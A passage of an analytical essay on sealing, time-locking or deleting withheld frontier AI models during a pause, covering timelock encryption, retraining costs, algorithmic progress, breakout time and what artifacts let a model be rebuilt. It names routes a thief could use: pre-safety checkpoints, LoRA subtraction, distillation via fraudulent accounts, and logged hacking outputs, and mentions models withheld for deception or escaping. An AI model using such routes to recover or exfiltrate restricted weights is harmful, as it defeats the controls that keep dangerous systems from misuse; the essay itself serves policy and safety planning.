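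The maker can skip the repeated squaring because they know the two primes, 23 and 47. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power of 2^10, or 2^1024. The maker subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results to get 22 × 46 = 1,012. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 1,012 powers, so 2^1024 leaves the same remainder as 2^12, which is 4,096. Dividing 4,096 by 1,081, the product of the primes, leaves a remainder of 853.

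The shortcut saves little with ten squarings, but with 80 trillion squarings and an *n* of about 2,048 bits, it lets the maker finish in a few thousand steps, which take a fraction of a second. The maker then destroys the primes. Anyone who later works out the primes from *n* can take the same shortcut, so a large quantum computer would defeat the puzzle.

### The 35-year puzzle that lasted twenty

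In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of a computing laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Solving it required about 80 trillion squarings and was meant to take about 35 years, after which the laboratory would open a time capsule. Rivest explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he chose this number by estimating that a computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings a second in the programming language Java. He then assumed that speeds would grow by 22 per cent a year until 2012 and by 7.5 per cent a year after that.

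By 2011 he expected the puzzle to last longer than planned, because computers' speed at step-by-step work was increasing more slowly than he had predicted, according to The Kurzweil Library's *MIT computational puzzle still unsolved after more than a decade* (2011).

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019. He used an ordinary home-computer processor, and Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, put the work at three years and three months. A second team finished on 10 May after two months, using a better squaring method and a chip that engineers can rewire for a single task (MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*).

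Fabrot's machine averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, roughly 14 times the speed that Rivest's forecast implied for those years. The second team managed about 15 million, more than 200 times the forecast. Nobody found a way to skip steps. Rivest had underestimated how fast computers would perform each one, and his 2011 correction went in the wrong direction.

The two solvers worked at almost the same time, but one was about 20 times faster, which is a serious problem for a developer. A puzzle that would take the faster team three years to solve would take an ordinary computer about 60 years, and the developer can't know which kind of machine a thief will have.

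Rivest's replacement puzzle is much harder to solve early. It requires 2^56 squarings with a 3,072-bit *n*, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). That is about 900 times as many squarings as LCS35 and would take about 150 years at the second team's speed, but MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives the puzzle's expected life as at least 15 years.

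A puzzle's delay also starts only when someone begins solving it. A ten-year puzzle takes ten years of continuous computing, so if nobody starts for five years, the solution arrives after fifteen. Rivest and colleagues therefore thought puzzles were best suited to delays of less than about a month.

The worst drawback of using a time-lock puzzle for a withheld model is that a thief can also solve it. Someone who steals an archive locked only by a puzzle can immediately start the repeated squaring needed to open it, even if the owner has not started.

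### Networks that publish a key on a set date

Rivest and his co-authors also suggested relying on several trusted agents, each of whom would publish a new secret every hour or so. A sender would split a key among them and lock each share under a secret that its agent would publish on the chosen date.

A public network called drand now offers something similar. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, runs the network, and each member holds a share of a key that nobody has ever seen whole. Every three seconds, enough members use their shares together to sign the number of the current round, and the network publishes the signature.

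*tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, presents a way to use these signatures as decryption keys. In identity-based encryption, any text can act as a public key, so a developer can encrypt the key to its archive under the number of a future round. Only the network's signature on that number will decrypt it. A date three years away is about 31.6 million rounds ahead. Nobody has to keep a computer working on the decryption in the meantime, and the network's operators don't need to know that the archive exists, so nobody can lobby them about it.

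Once the date arrives, anyone with a copy of the archive can open it, and even the person who encrypted it can't stop them. Gailly and colleagues point out that the sender can add an ordinary layer of encryption so that only one chosen recipient can read the contents. A developer should add this layer, because a thief would then also need the developer's key.

The lock can be opened early if enough operators are dishonest. When Gailly and colleagues wrote, the network had 23 nodes, and any 13 could produce a signature. Thirteen dishonest operators could have signed a round years early and opened everything locked to that round.

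*drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a software error that, from June 2024 to February 2025, let operators send key-management commands to one another's machines. A single rogue operator could have expelled the others and lowered the threshold until it could recover the whole key. McClurg is confident that nobody did this on a major network, because everyone would have noticed, but that would not have helped a developer whose archive the attacker had already copied. Auditors had checked the changes to the cryptography, and developers had reviewed every line of the new version. A member of the League found the error while writing a separate version of the software.

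The network can also disappear before the date arrives. In March 2023 drand launched its fastnet network, but users soon found that its signatures did not follow a technical standard, so the League voted to replace it. Romailler (2023), in *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`*, warned that the operators would delete their shares after the shutdown, then planned for December, and that files locked to later dates could then never be opened. The operators couldn't contact the people affected because they didn't know who was using the network. drand later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move. A developer that had used fastnet to lock its only copy of a model until 2026 would have permanently lost access to it.

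A long pause makes such a shutdown more likely. The grant-tracking site Karma lists the network's maintenance for 2026 as a series of quarterly projects. The cryptography may not last either. A quantum computer could decrypt everything early, according to drand's *Timelock Encryption*.

Governments would have good reason to set up a better-funded network for sealed models, with more operators and regular audits. The public network was built for purposes such as lotteries and sealed bids, and a dangerous frontier model would be a far more tempting target.

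### Encryption that opens for a proof

Sanjam Garg and three colleagues introduced witness encryption in their 2013 paper *Witness Encryption and its Applications*. The sender encrypts a message under a mathematical statement, and anyone with a proof of the statement, called a witness, can decrypt the message, but nobody can if the statement is false. The sender does not need to know whether the statement is true. For example, the statement could be that a certain crossword has a solution, in which case the completed crossword would be the key.

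*Non trivial witness encryption and Null iO from standard assumptions* (2022) gives the example of a bitcoin reward encrypted so that anyone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis below a certain length can unlock it. This kind of lock would be a poor way to store a dangerous model, because it would tend to open first for whoever had the AI system best at proving theorems.

Nobody can yet build a practical form of witness encryption that works for any statement. A 2025 presentation hosted by NIST says that this needs more work, although special-purpose versions are already useful. Devadas, Jain and colleagues note in *Succinct Witness Encryption for Batch Languages and Applications* that every known general scheme with short encrypted messages relies on strong assumptions that cryptographers have not been able to reduce to standard ones. A developer should not rely on these schemes to secure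 a dangerous model.

Even a perfect scheme would need a mathematical statement, and "this model is now safe to use" isn't one. Safety depends on what the model does in untested situations, what defences other people have built, and how much risk a society will accept. The developer could instead choose a statement that a computer can check, such as "four of these seven officials have signed this release order". The four signatures would then be the witness, and the encryption would do the same job as a key split among seven people but rely on much less reliable mathematics.

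### Smart contracts and secure chips

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, where many computers check each step and no single owner can alter the result. Gailly and colleagues suggest that a network like drand could use such a program to decide when to release a key. The sender would attach a condition to the encrypted file. Once the program's output showed that the condition had been met, the operators would sign the condition, which would release the key. Randamu, the company that maintains drand's software, has launched a test network for this kind of decryption, run by some members of the League (Journal of Cyber Policy's *Randamu Launches “drand dcrypt” Testnet*).

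Using a smart contract to control decryption works well when the condition is a fact already recorded on the blockchain, such as the date or the balance of an account. If the condition is an outside event, such as a treaty ending or a model passing a safety test, someone has to report it to the contract, and whoever controls that report controls whether the model can be decrypted.

A secure chip could hold the key instead and release it under a fixed program. Rivest and his co-authors noted that their trusted agents were simple enough to build into small tamper-proof devices. The trusted execution environments described earlier could do the same job and prove to outsiders which program they were running. The chip would need a reliable source of the time, since the machine's owner may be able to change its clock. It could require drand's signature for the agreed date, which should not exist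 before then. But the chip would have to survive years of storage and resist tampering by anyone who had it in a laboratory. Its program would still depend on people to report that a pause had ended.

### When nobody knows how long the pause will last

If a developer locks a model for three years and the pause lasts five, the lock opens two years too soon. The developer can lock its own copy again with a later date, if its managers still want to, but it can't change the date on a stolen copy. If the pause ends after one year, the developer must wait two more years or retrain the model.

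In the running example, a theft costs far more than retraining, so a developer that is unsure of the date should choose a late one. But a model locked for thirty years is little more useful to its owner than a deleted one, and the file will still open one day. Researchers also couldn't open it in an emergency, for instance to study how a related model had escaped.

### A minimum delay before a committee can act

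Timed encryption is more useful as an addition to a split key. Before sealing the model, staff could hide its key in a four-week puzzle and then encrypt the puzzle under a second key, divided among the shareholders. Opening the model would take a vote, followed by four weeks of repeated squaring to solve the puzzle. Shareholders who lost the vote could use that time to go to court or warn their governments. The majority could not skip the wait, as it could if the delay existed only in the rules.

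Once the puzzle is released, anyone who has a copy can solve it. The shareholders should therefore divide up a third key and combine it only after a second vote at the end of the four weeks. They should set the puzzle for the fastest hardware available and own some of that hardware themselves. They should also expect the delay to shrink. If machines become ten times faster at squaring during the pause, a four-week puzzle will take less than three days.

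### An expiry date for the key

The other useful rule is that the custodians destroy the key on a fixed date unless they have voted to keep it. If they forget, quarrel or run out of money, the model is lost, whereas a time-lock would still open. Forgetting is a real possibility, as ScienceAlert reported that when Fabrot solved the LCS35 puzzle, the director of the MIT laboratory responsible for it didn't know it existed.

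No cipher can make a key stop working on a certain date, so expiry depends on people or hardware. If custodians have split the key, it can expire even if some of them dishonestly keep their shares. For fastnet's last months, the League planned 14 nodes with a threshold of eight, so if seven operators had deleted their shares, the other seven could not have produced a signature. Custodians could also keep their shares in tamper-resistant devices, each with its own clock and battery, that erase the shares unless the group sends a signed renewal.

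The custodians would need a test for deciding whether to renew the key. Using the earlier figures of $100 million a year in expected harm from theft and a $250 million cost of deletion, they should renew it only if they expect the pause to end within two and a half years.

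## What it costs to make a deleted model again

The $500 million retraining cost in the earlier examples is close to one of the few public estimates for a real frontier model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million on the final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model. Developing a new model costs far more than its final training run, but a developer that deletes the weights and keeps its code, data and settings can skip much of the other work the second time.

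### The final training run

The Grok 4 estimate starts from 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for a little over 100 days. Renting the chips at about $2 an hour each would cost $490 million. Adding the wear on purchased chips to the electricity bill gives the same total. Both calculations rely on the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague statements, so any error in it would affect both totals.

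Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low figures give a cost of about $130 million and the high ones $1.2 billion. There appears to be no public estimate of what it cost to train GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. If 100,000 chips ran for 100 days at $3 per chip per hour, the run would have cost $720 million.

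Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and predicted that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained a year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts a slower rise, roughly tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, but the chart can include only models whose cost somebody has estimated. Retraining a late-2026 model soon after deleting it would probably cost the developer more than $500 million.

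### Experiments, data, staff and delay

Most of the computing for a new model is done before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only 9.6 per cent of it on the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. The rest of the money went on trial runs, synthetic training data, tests of new ideas and models that the companies never released.

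A developer that has kept good records knows which ideas worked. On these figures, OpenAI could have remade its released models for about $500 million instead of $5 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because part of the $5 billion paid for research on later models, and because the developer would need some new trial runs if its chips or software had changed since.

Training data and reinforcement learning tasks are files, so they cost very little to keep but would be expensive to buy again. In a January 2026 article that drew on 18 people in the industry, Barber and Denain reported typical prices of $200 to $2,000 for one task with its automatic grader. A simulated practice website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such simulated environments.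 Good ones also take time to make, because the builders must keep revising the graders until models can no longer cheat them.

A developer that keeps its training tasks after deleting a model still has to pay again for the computing needed to train on them, which one estimate puts at about $2,400 per task. If it had 100,000 tasks that cost $1,000 each, keeping them would save $100 million, but training on them again would cost $240 million. The kept data would also help a thief rebuild the model.

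Staff are a smaller expense than computing. In accounts Epoch AI collected for 2025, they made up 15 per cent of MiniMax's spending and 23 per cent of Z.ai's. Anthropic's staff and other non-computing costs together were about 30 per cent. Retraining from a known recipe should need a smaller team for a few months. But after a pause of several years, many of the original engineers may have left, and written records rarely contain everything they knew.

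Delay could cost more than the training run itself. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run took three to five and a half months, and a developer has to test a new model after training it. Anthropic reportedly had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and kept about 40 per cent of it after paying to run its models. If a company of that size had nothing to sell for four months, it would lose about $600 million. The loss would be smaller if it could keep selling older models.

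The leading companies can afford to retrain a deleted model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a $500 million training run would cost about 5 per cent of that. The chips may be harder to find than the money. A site with 100,000 H100s costs roughly $5 billion to build, and a company that already has one would have to take it off other work for months.

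### How the cost falls over time

A developer that waits will pay less. If the cost today is *C*₀ and it falls by a factor of *g* each year, the cost after *t* years is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

If *g* is 3, for example, a run that costs $500 million today would cost about $167 million after one year and $56 million after two.

Two trends contribute to *g*, and their effects multiply. Chips become cheaper for the same performance, and better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. If better algorithms and data also halve the computing needed each year, *g* is 1.49 × 2, or about 3.

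| What improves | *g* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Chips only | 1.49 | $336 million | $225 million | $151 million |
| Chips, and methods twofold a year | 3 | $167 million | $56 million | $19 million |
| Chips, and methods threefold a year | 4.5 | $112 million | $25 million | $6 million |
| Chips, and methods tenfold a year | 15 | $34 million | $2 million | $0.2 million |

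### How quickly training methods improve

Published estimates span almost the whole range in the table. In February 2026 Epoch AI reviewed them and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The author suggested that the best guess might vary from day to day.

One common way to measure how quickly the computing needed for a given benchmark score falls is to compare the models that reached that score with the least computing at different dates. Few models have the necessary public data, so one odd pair can distort the result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computing. If that pace held for a year, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data at once, usually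 assuming that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest recent estimate of algorithmic progress, 16-fold or 60-fold a year depending on how the trends are averaged. It forecasts about 20-fold for the following year. These figures measure how quickly developers can match an ability that somebody else has already reached, which is close to what remaking a deleted model involves.

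But companies that are catching up can often train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the computing used to train the original. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If every frontier developer had deleted its best model because of a pause, nobody would have a stronger one to learn from, and the cost of retraining would fall more slowly than MIRI's figures suggest. Some of the studies Epoch AI reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid improvement, so distillation cannot explain all of it.

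Lower estimates are around threefold or fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique from February 2026, lists three that nearly agree, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because one of the three comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studied the price of running models at a given level of performance. That price can fall without any change in the cost of training them.

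### Whether a pause would slow the fall

The cost of making a deleted model again depends on where past improvements came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Inventions they had not tested added less than another tenfold.

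Much of the missing gain appeared only in larger models. At one small scale, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth as much computing as the older design it replaced, and at a scale thirty times larger it needed only a twenty-sixth. If this pattern holds, a pause that limits the size of training runs would slow progress even without a ban on research, because researchers could no longer test which ideas work at full size. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, a hundred thousand times more.

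Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that most of the gains attributed to better algorithms came from better data. A pause would probably do less to stop these gains than others, because companies could keep improving data and practice tasks for the models they were still allowed to train. A developer could later use the same material to remake a forbidden model. Models have also improved over the past year or so without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

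The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances frontier AI and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Enforcing such a ban is harder than monitoring chips, since a useful experiment may need only a few of them. Manufacturers would also have reason to keep improving chips for the AI services the treaty still permits. A strict pause could therefore bring *g* down towards 1.49, but *g* would reach 1 only if chips also stopped getting cheaper.

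### Seven years of remaking GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, estimates that its final training run cost about $43,000. In July 2024 he trained a model of the same size and similar ability for $672, using eight H100 GPUs for 24 hours. By January 2026 he needed three hours on the same kind of machine, and paid about $73.

That is a 590-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year for chips and methods together. This rate is close to the illustrative threefold and far below the 15-fold in the table. The pace was not steady. Between 2024 and 2026, training time on the same hardware fell eightfold in a year and a half, so methods alone improved about fourfold a year.

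GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, so the fall in its training cost may not apply to a frontier model hundreds of times larger. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the cost of training a large model should fall faster than GPT-2's did. But Karpathy and others worked openly and could copy one another's improvements, which developers of a forbidden model could not do.

### Why the same recipe makes a different model

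Karpathy's models match GPT-2's scores but have different weights. Even a developer that followed its own training recipe exactly would probably not get the same weights twice.

Some of the differences come from deliberate randomness. Before training starts, a program fills the model with random weights and shuffles the training data. The program generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a developer that has kept the seed can repeat these steps.

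Rounding is harder to control because its effect depends on the order in which numbers are added. A chip that kept only three digits would round 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice would still give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working together may add their results in a slightly different order each time. Each training step builds on the one before, so tiny differences grow. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the model learns from its own attempts, and one changed word can change the rest of the attempt, its score and the resulting adjustment to the weights.

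Studies suggest that a model's general ability varies little when its training is repeated. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, with up to 410 million weights, using nine new random seeds for each size. Most runs of a given size learned in much the same way, though a few went wrong.

Behaviour in unusual situations can vary far more than scores on standard tests. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen gave one language model the same further training 100 times with different random seeds. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Some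 versions got every such pair wrong, while the best got 66 per cent right.

These models were tiny by current standards. If the pattern holds for frontier models, a developer could expect retraining to restore a deleted model's general ability, but not necessarily the deception or other behaviour that led it to withhold the model. The new model might be safer or less safe than the original, so the developer would have to repeat all its safety tests. Researchers studying why the original misbehaved might never see the same fault again.

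### What an exact copy would require

To recreate the weights bit for bit, the developer would need the original seeds, data order and software, and the same type and number of chips connected in the same way. It would also need software that always adds numbers in a fixed order, and a record of every interruption. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. After each interruption, the system has to resume from exactly the same state, even if engineers have replaced a chip.

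Fixing the order of the arithmetic slows computation. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed all randomness, and got 80 different answers. With software that fixed the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical, but they took about 60 per cent longer to produce. A developer would face a similar slowdown whenever the model attempted tasks during reinforcement learning.

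After a long pause, the original chips may no longer exist. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found a way to get identical results from different types of Nvidia chips, by calculating more precisely than necessary and recording how the first chip rounded its results. The developer has to make this recording during the original run, and they tested the method only on models with at most 117 million weights. Nobody appears to have repeated a frontier run exactly, so for now a developer that wants the same model back has to keep the weights.

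### How soon others could make the same model

Deletion costs the developer less as retraining gets cheaper. If *g* is 3 and there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will want the model back after two years, the expected cost of deletion is about $28 million, compared with $250 million at today's prices.

The low cost of remaking a model also shortens the time for which deletion protects anyone. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Six months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. If OpenAI had deleted GPT-2 on the day it announced the model, the deletion would have protected people for only about six months. Biologists face a similar problem with viruses that laboratories can synthesise. One laboratory has already synthesised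 horsepox, a relative of smallpox.

The time until a group with budget *B* can afford a run follows from the same formula:

*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *B*) / ln *g*

Suppose a criminal group has $5 million and the run costs $500 million today. The group would have to wait 4.2 years if *g* is 3 and 1.7 years if *g* is 15. If a pause stopped all progress except in chips, the wait would be 11.5 years.

Outsiders without the recipe would have to wait longer, because they would also need to pay for experiments. But they would not have to repeat all of the original developer's work. Denain and Wu list several ways companies learn from the leader, including publications, rumours, the behaviour of released models and the knowledge that something is possible. They expected companies catching up to spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not,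 and three companies are too few to settle how much outsiders save.

If only one country pauses, its rivals may soon match a model deleted there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An American developer that deleted its best model during such a pause would keep that model's capabilities out of the world for about that long.

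### Breakout time

An agreement among countries could aim to maintain a fixed breakout time for all of them. Breakout time is the arms control term for how long a country that abandons an agreement would need to get what it forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, up from American officials' earlier estimate of two to three months. To lengthen the time, Iran sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and dismantled thousands of enrichment centrifuges.

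A proposal from September 2026 applies the same idea to an AI pause. It would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to build gravely dangerous AI, such as AI that improves itself without human help or enables attacks with engineered viruses. The margin is wide because nobody can forecast AI progress precisely. Even if the estimate were badly wrong, other countries should still have a year to notice and react.

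Under this proposal, governments could lengthen breakout time by deleting models, limiting chips or both. Allowing GPT-6 might require a chip limit twice as strict as allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 would. The proposal favours destroying the weights of at least GPT-6, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, partly because such models help researchers build their successors, whereas a stock of uranium does not speed up further enrichment. Deletion cannot set anyone back further than the best model whose weights are already public, which the proposal places six to eight months behind the frontier.

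If a withheld model is already dangerous, its breakout time depends on whether a copy exists. A government that has the encrypted file and the key could run the model within days. If every copy is gone, the government has to train the model again. The table shows how long it would take to repeat Grok 4's training, which used 246 million chip-hours, with the original methods and with methods that have improved threefold or tenfold a year for two years. It assumes the work divides perfectly among the chips and nothing goes wrong.

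| H100s available | Original methods | Two years at threefold | Two years at tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 102 days | 11 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 2.8 years | 114 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 28 years | 3.1 years | 102 days |
| 16 | 1,750 years | 195 years | 18 years |

A country with 100,000 chips and the training recipe could retrain a deleted model in a little over three months, so deletion alone would not give the world a year's warning. With only 10,000 chips, retraining would take almost three years, but two years of secret research could reduce that to a few months or less.

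If a pause forbids large groups of chips, a developer that deletes its model cannot legally train it again at any price. It would have to wait until the pause ended and then assemble the chips again.

The same limits make a stored copy much more dangerous. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could run a compressed model immediately, but retraining one on them with today's methods would take centuries. Someone who stole the weights would bypass the most effective part of the agreement, so the case for deletion is strongest in a pause with strict limits on chips.

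A fixed limit on training would weaken as methods improved. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the draft treaty's maximum for new runs. If methods became three times as efficient each year despite the ban on research, an equally capable model could be trained within the limit after 5.7 years, or after 2.7 years if they became ten times as efficient each year. The September proposal would therefore let the body in charge tighten the rules as methods improved. If someone leaked a better training method, the body could lower the permitted level of ability and order developers to delete the strongest models they had been allowed to keep.

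## What is left from which a deleted model could be rebuilt

A developer will rarely have to rebuild a deleted frontier model from random weights, the starting point assumed in the retraining costs above. Training leaves behind earlier checkpoints, variants, logs and notes, which make the model easier to rebuild, both for the developer and for a thief.

The table gives rough, illustrative figures for a model whose final training run took 100 days and cost $500 million.

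| What is left | What it gives back | Further training needed |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint from the last few days | Nearly the whole model | None, or about $5 million for each missing day |
| A fine-tuned or compressed version | Nearly the whole model | None, or very little |
| A complete record of a deterministic run | The exact weights | The whole run, or only the end of it if a late checkpoint survives |
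| A smaller model distilled from it | Many of its abilities | None |
| Logs of its outputs, and synthetic data it wrote | Some of its abilities, and perhaps its faults | A small part of the run, if another capable model is available to train |
| Training tasks and graders | No weights | Most of the run |
| Code and settings | No weights | The whole run, but few experiments |
| What staff remember | No weights | The whole run and some of the experiments |

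### Checkpoints and variants

A checkpoint from late in training is already a working model. Someone who steals it can run it the same day and may never notice that it lacks the last day's training.

A thief who wanted to finish the training would need the data, the code and preferably the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. The program can rebuild these averages with a little extra training, but a thief who has them can continue the run almost as if it had never stopped. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), a study of how networks come to generalise, resumed runs matched uninterrupted ones to within one part in a million on every logged quantity. A resumed frontier run on thousands of chips would probably match less closely.

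An earlier checkpoint can be more dangerous than the final weights. Late in training, developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so a checkpoint saved just before that stage may have the same abilities with fewer safeguards.

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, produces variants that are nearly as complete. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, a typical add-on has 160,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in the grid. If the developer stores the weights and the add-on separately, it still has the original model. If it has added them together, anyone with the combined weights and the add-on can subtract the add-on to recover the original, apart from rounding.

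Other kinds of fine-tuning change every weight, but usually only slightly, so most of the model's abilities survive. Deleting a withheld model would therefore achieve very little if the developer kept a variant fine-tuned to write software.

### A record that gives back the exact weights

A training run is a long calculation. The weights after each step depend only on the weights before it, the data used in that step, the settings and any random numbers:

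*next weights* = *F*(*current weights*, *data*, *settings*, *random numbers*)

Suppose the developer has recorded the random seed, the settings and the training data in the order it was used. If the same calculation always gives the same result, the developer could delete every checkpoint and still recover the identical model by repeating the training.

In ordinary training, rounding errors prevent a repeated run from producing exactly the same weights. The company Gensyn solved this problem for a small language model with 1.6 billion weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum and calculated each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. They also made the order of the data independent of the number of chips. Anyone can now replay a training step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get exactly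 the same weights.

The method Donaghy and colleagues used to let outsiders audit the training also makes deleting the weights reversible. The run took about 28 days on 48 H100s, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, roughly every 47 minutes. If Gensyn lost the final weights, it could rebuild them from the previous checkpoint in less than an hour.

Training ran about five times slower than with ordinary software. At that ratio, a $500 million run would cost $2.5 billion, and repeating it from the start would cost another $2.5 billion. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept this, so a record of this quality probably does not exist for any model withheld so far.

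Developers who did not prepare for exact replay before training cannot easily make up for it later. *TabOmics* (2026), a pair of models for biological data, has published settings and seeds for every training stage, but rerunning them does not reproduce the released weights. The original runs did not use deterministic arithmetic, and for most stages the developers had not fixed one of the seeds that determined the synthetic training data. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) warns that exact replay generally requires controls and checkpoints set up before training. Software settings alone may not be enough either. In experiments on a small image classifier for *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), deterministic settings only halved the difference between the original and replayed weights.

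Fine-tuning is easier to record because it involves far fewer steps. *ReplayAudit* (2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit. A developer that deleted a dangerous fine-tuned version but kept the base model and a record of the fine-tuning could restore that version exactly, for little more than the fine-tuning originally cost.

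For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the most useful records for rebuilding it are the logs of its attempts at tasks and their scores. Producing the attempts can take much of the computing used in this training. A developer that has saved the logs could use them to adjust the weights again without making a model repeat the tasks. Rounding errors could keep the rebuilt model from matching the deleted one exactly, but it might still be close.

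### Models trained on its outputs

Developers routinely distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and these keep working after the developer deletes the original.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek measured how much a student model can learn this way. It trained an existing model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with DeepSeek's R1, a model about twenty times larger. The student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, it solved only 47 per cent. Mathematics problems have short, checkable answers, so a student might not copy other abilities as well.

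A rival can do the same without access to any files. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for most of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which makes good training material, and to grade answers for reinforcement learning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had also found ways to collect outputs from OpenAI's models.

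Anthropic published no measurements of how much the three companies' models improved. The volumes show only that the companies thought Claude's answers were worth a lot of effort to obtain. As Fortune noted, it is also hard to distinguish illicit extraction from standard industry practice.

Deletion does remove one advantage these companies had, which is that they could choose their questions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone working from a deleted model's logs has only the answers already recorded.

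The logs of a withheld model may contain the answers a thief wants. If the developer withheld the model because it was too good at hacking, its testers will have recorded many successful attacks, with the reasoning and code for each. A few thousand of these records could be more useful to a thief than millions of ordinary conversations.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

The developer could delete the dangerous passages and keep the rest, but a model's outputs can carry its traits even when they appear to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe the basic experiment:

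1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves, say, cats.
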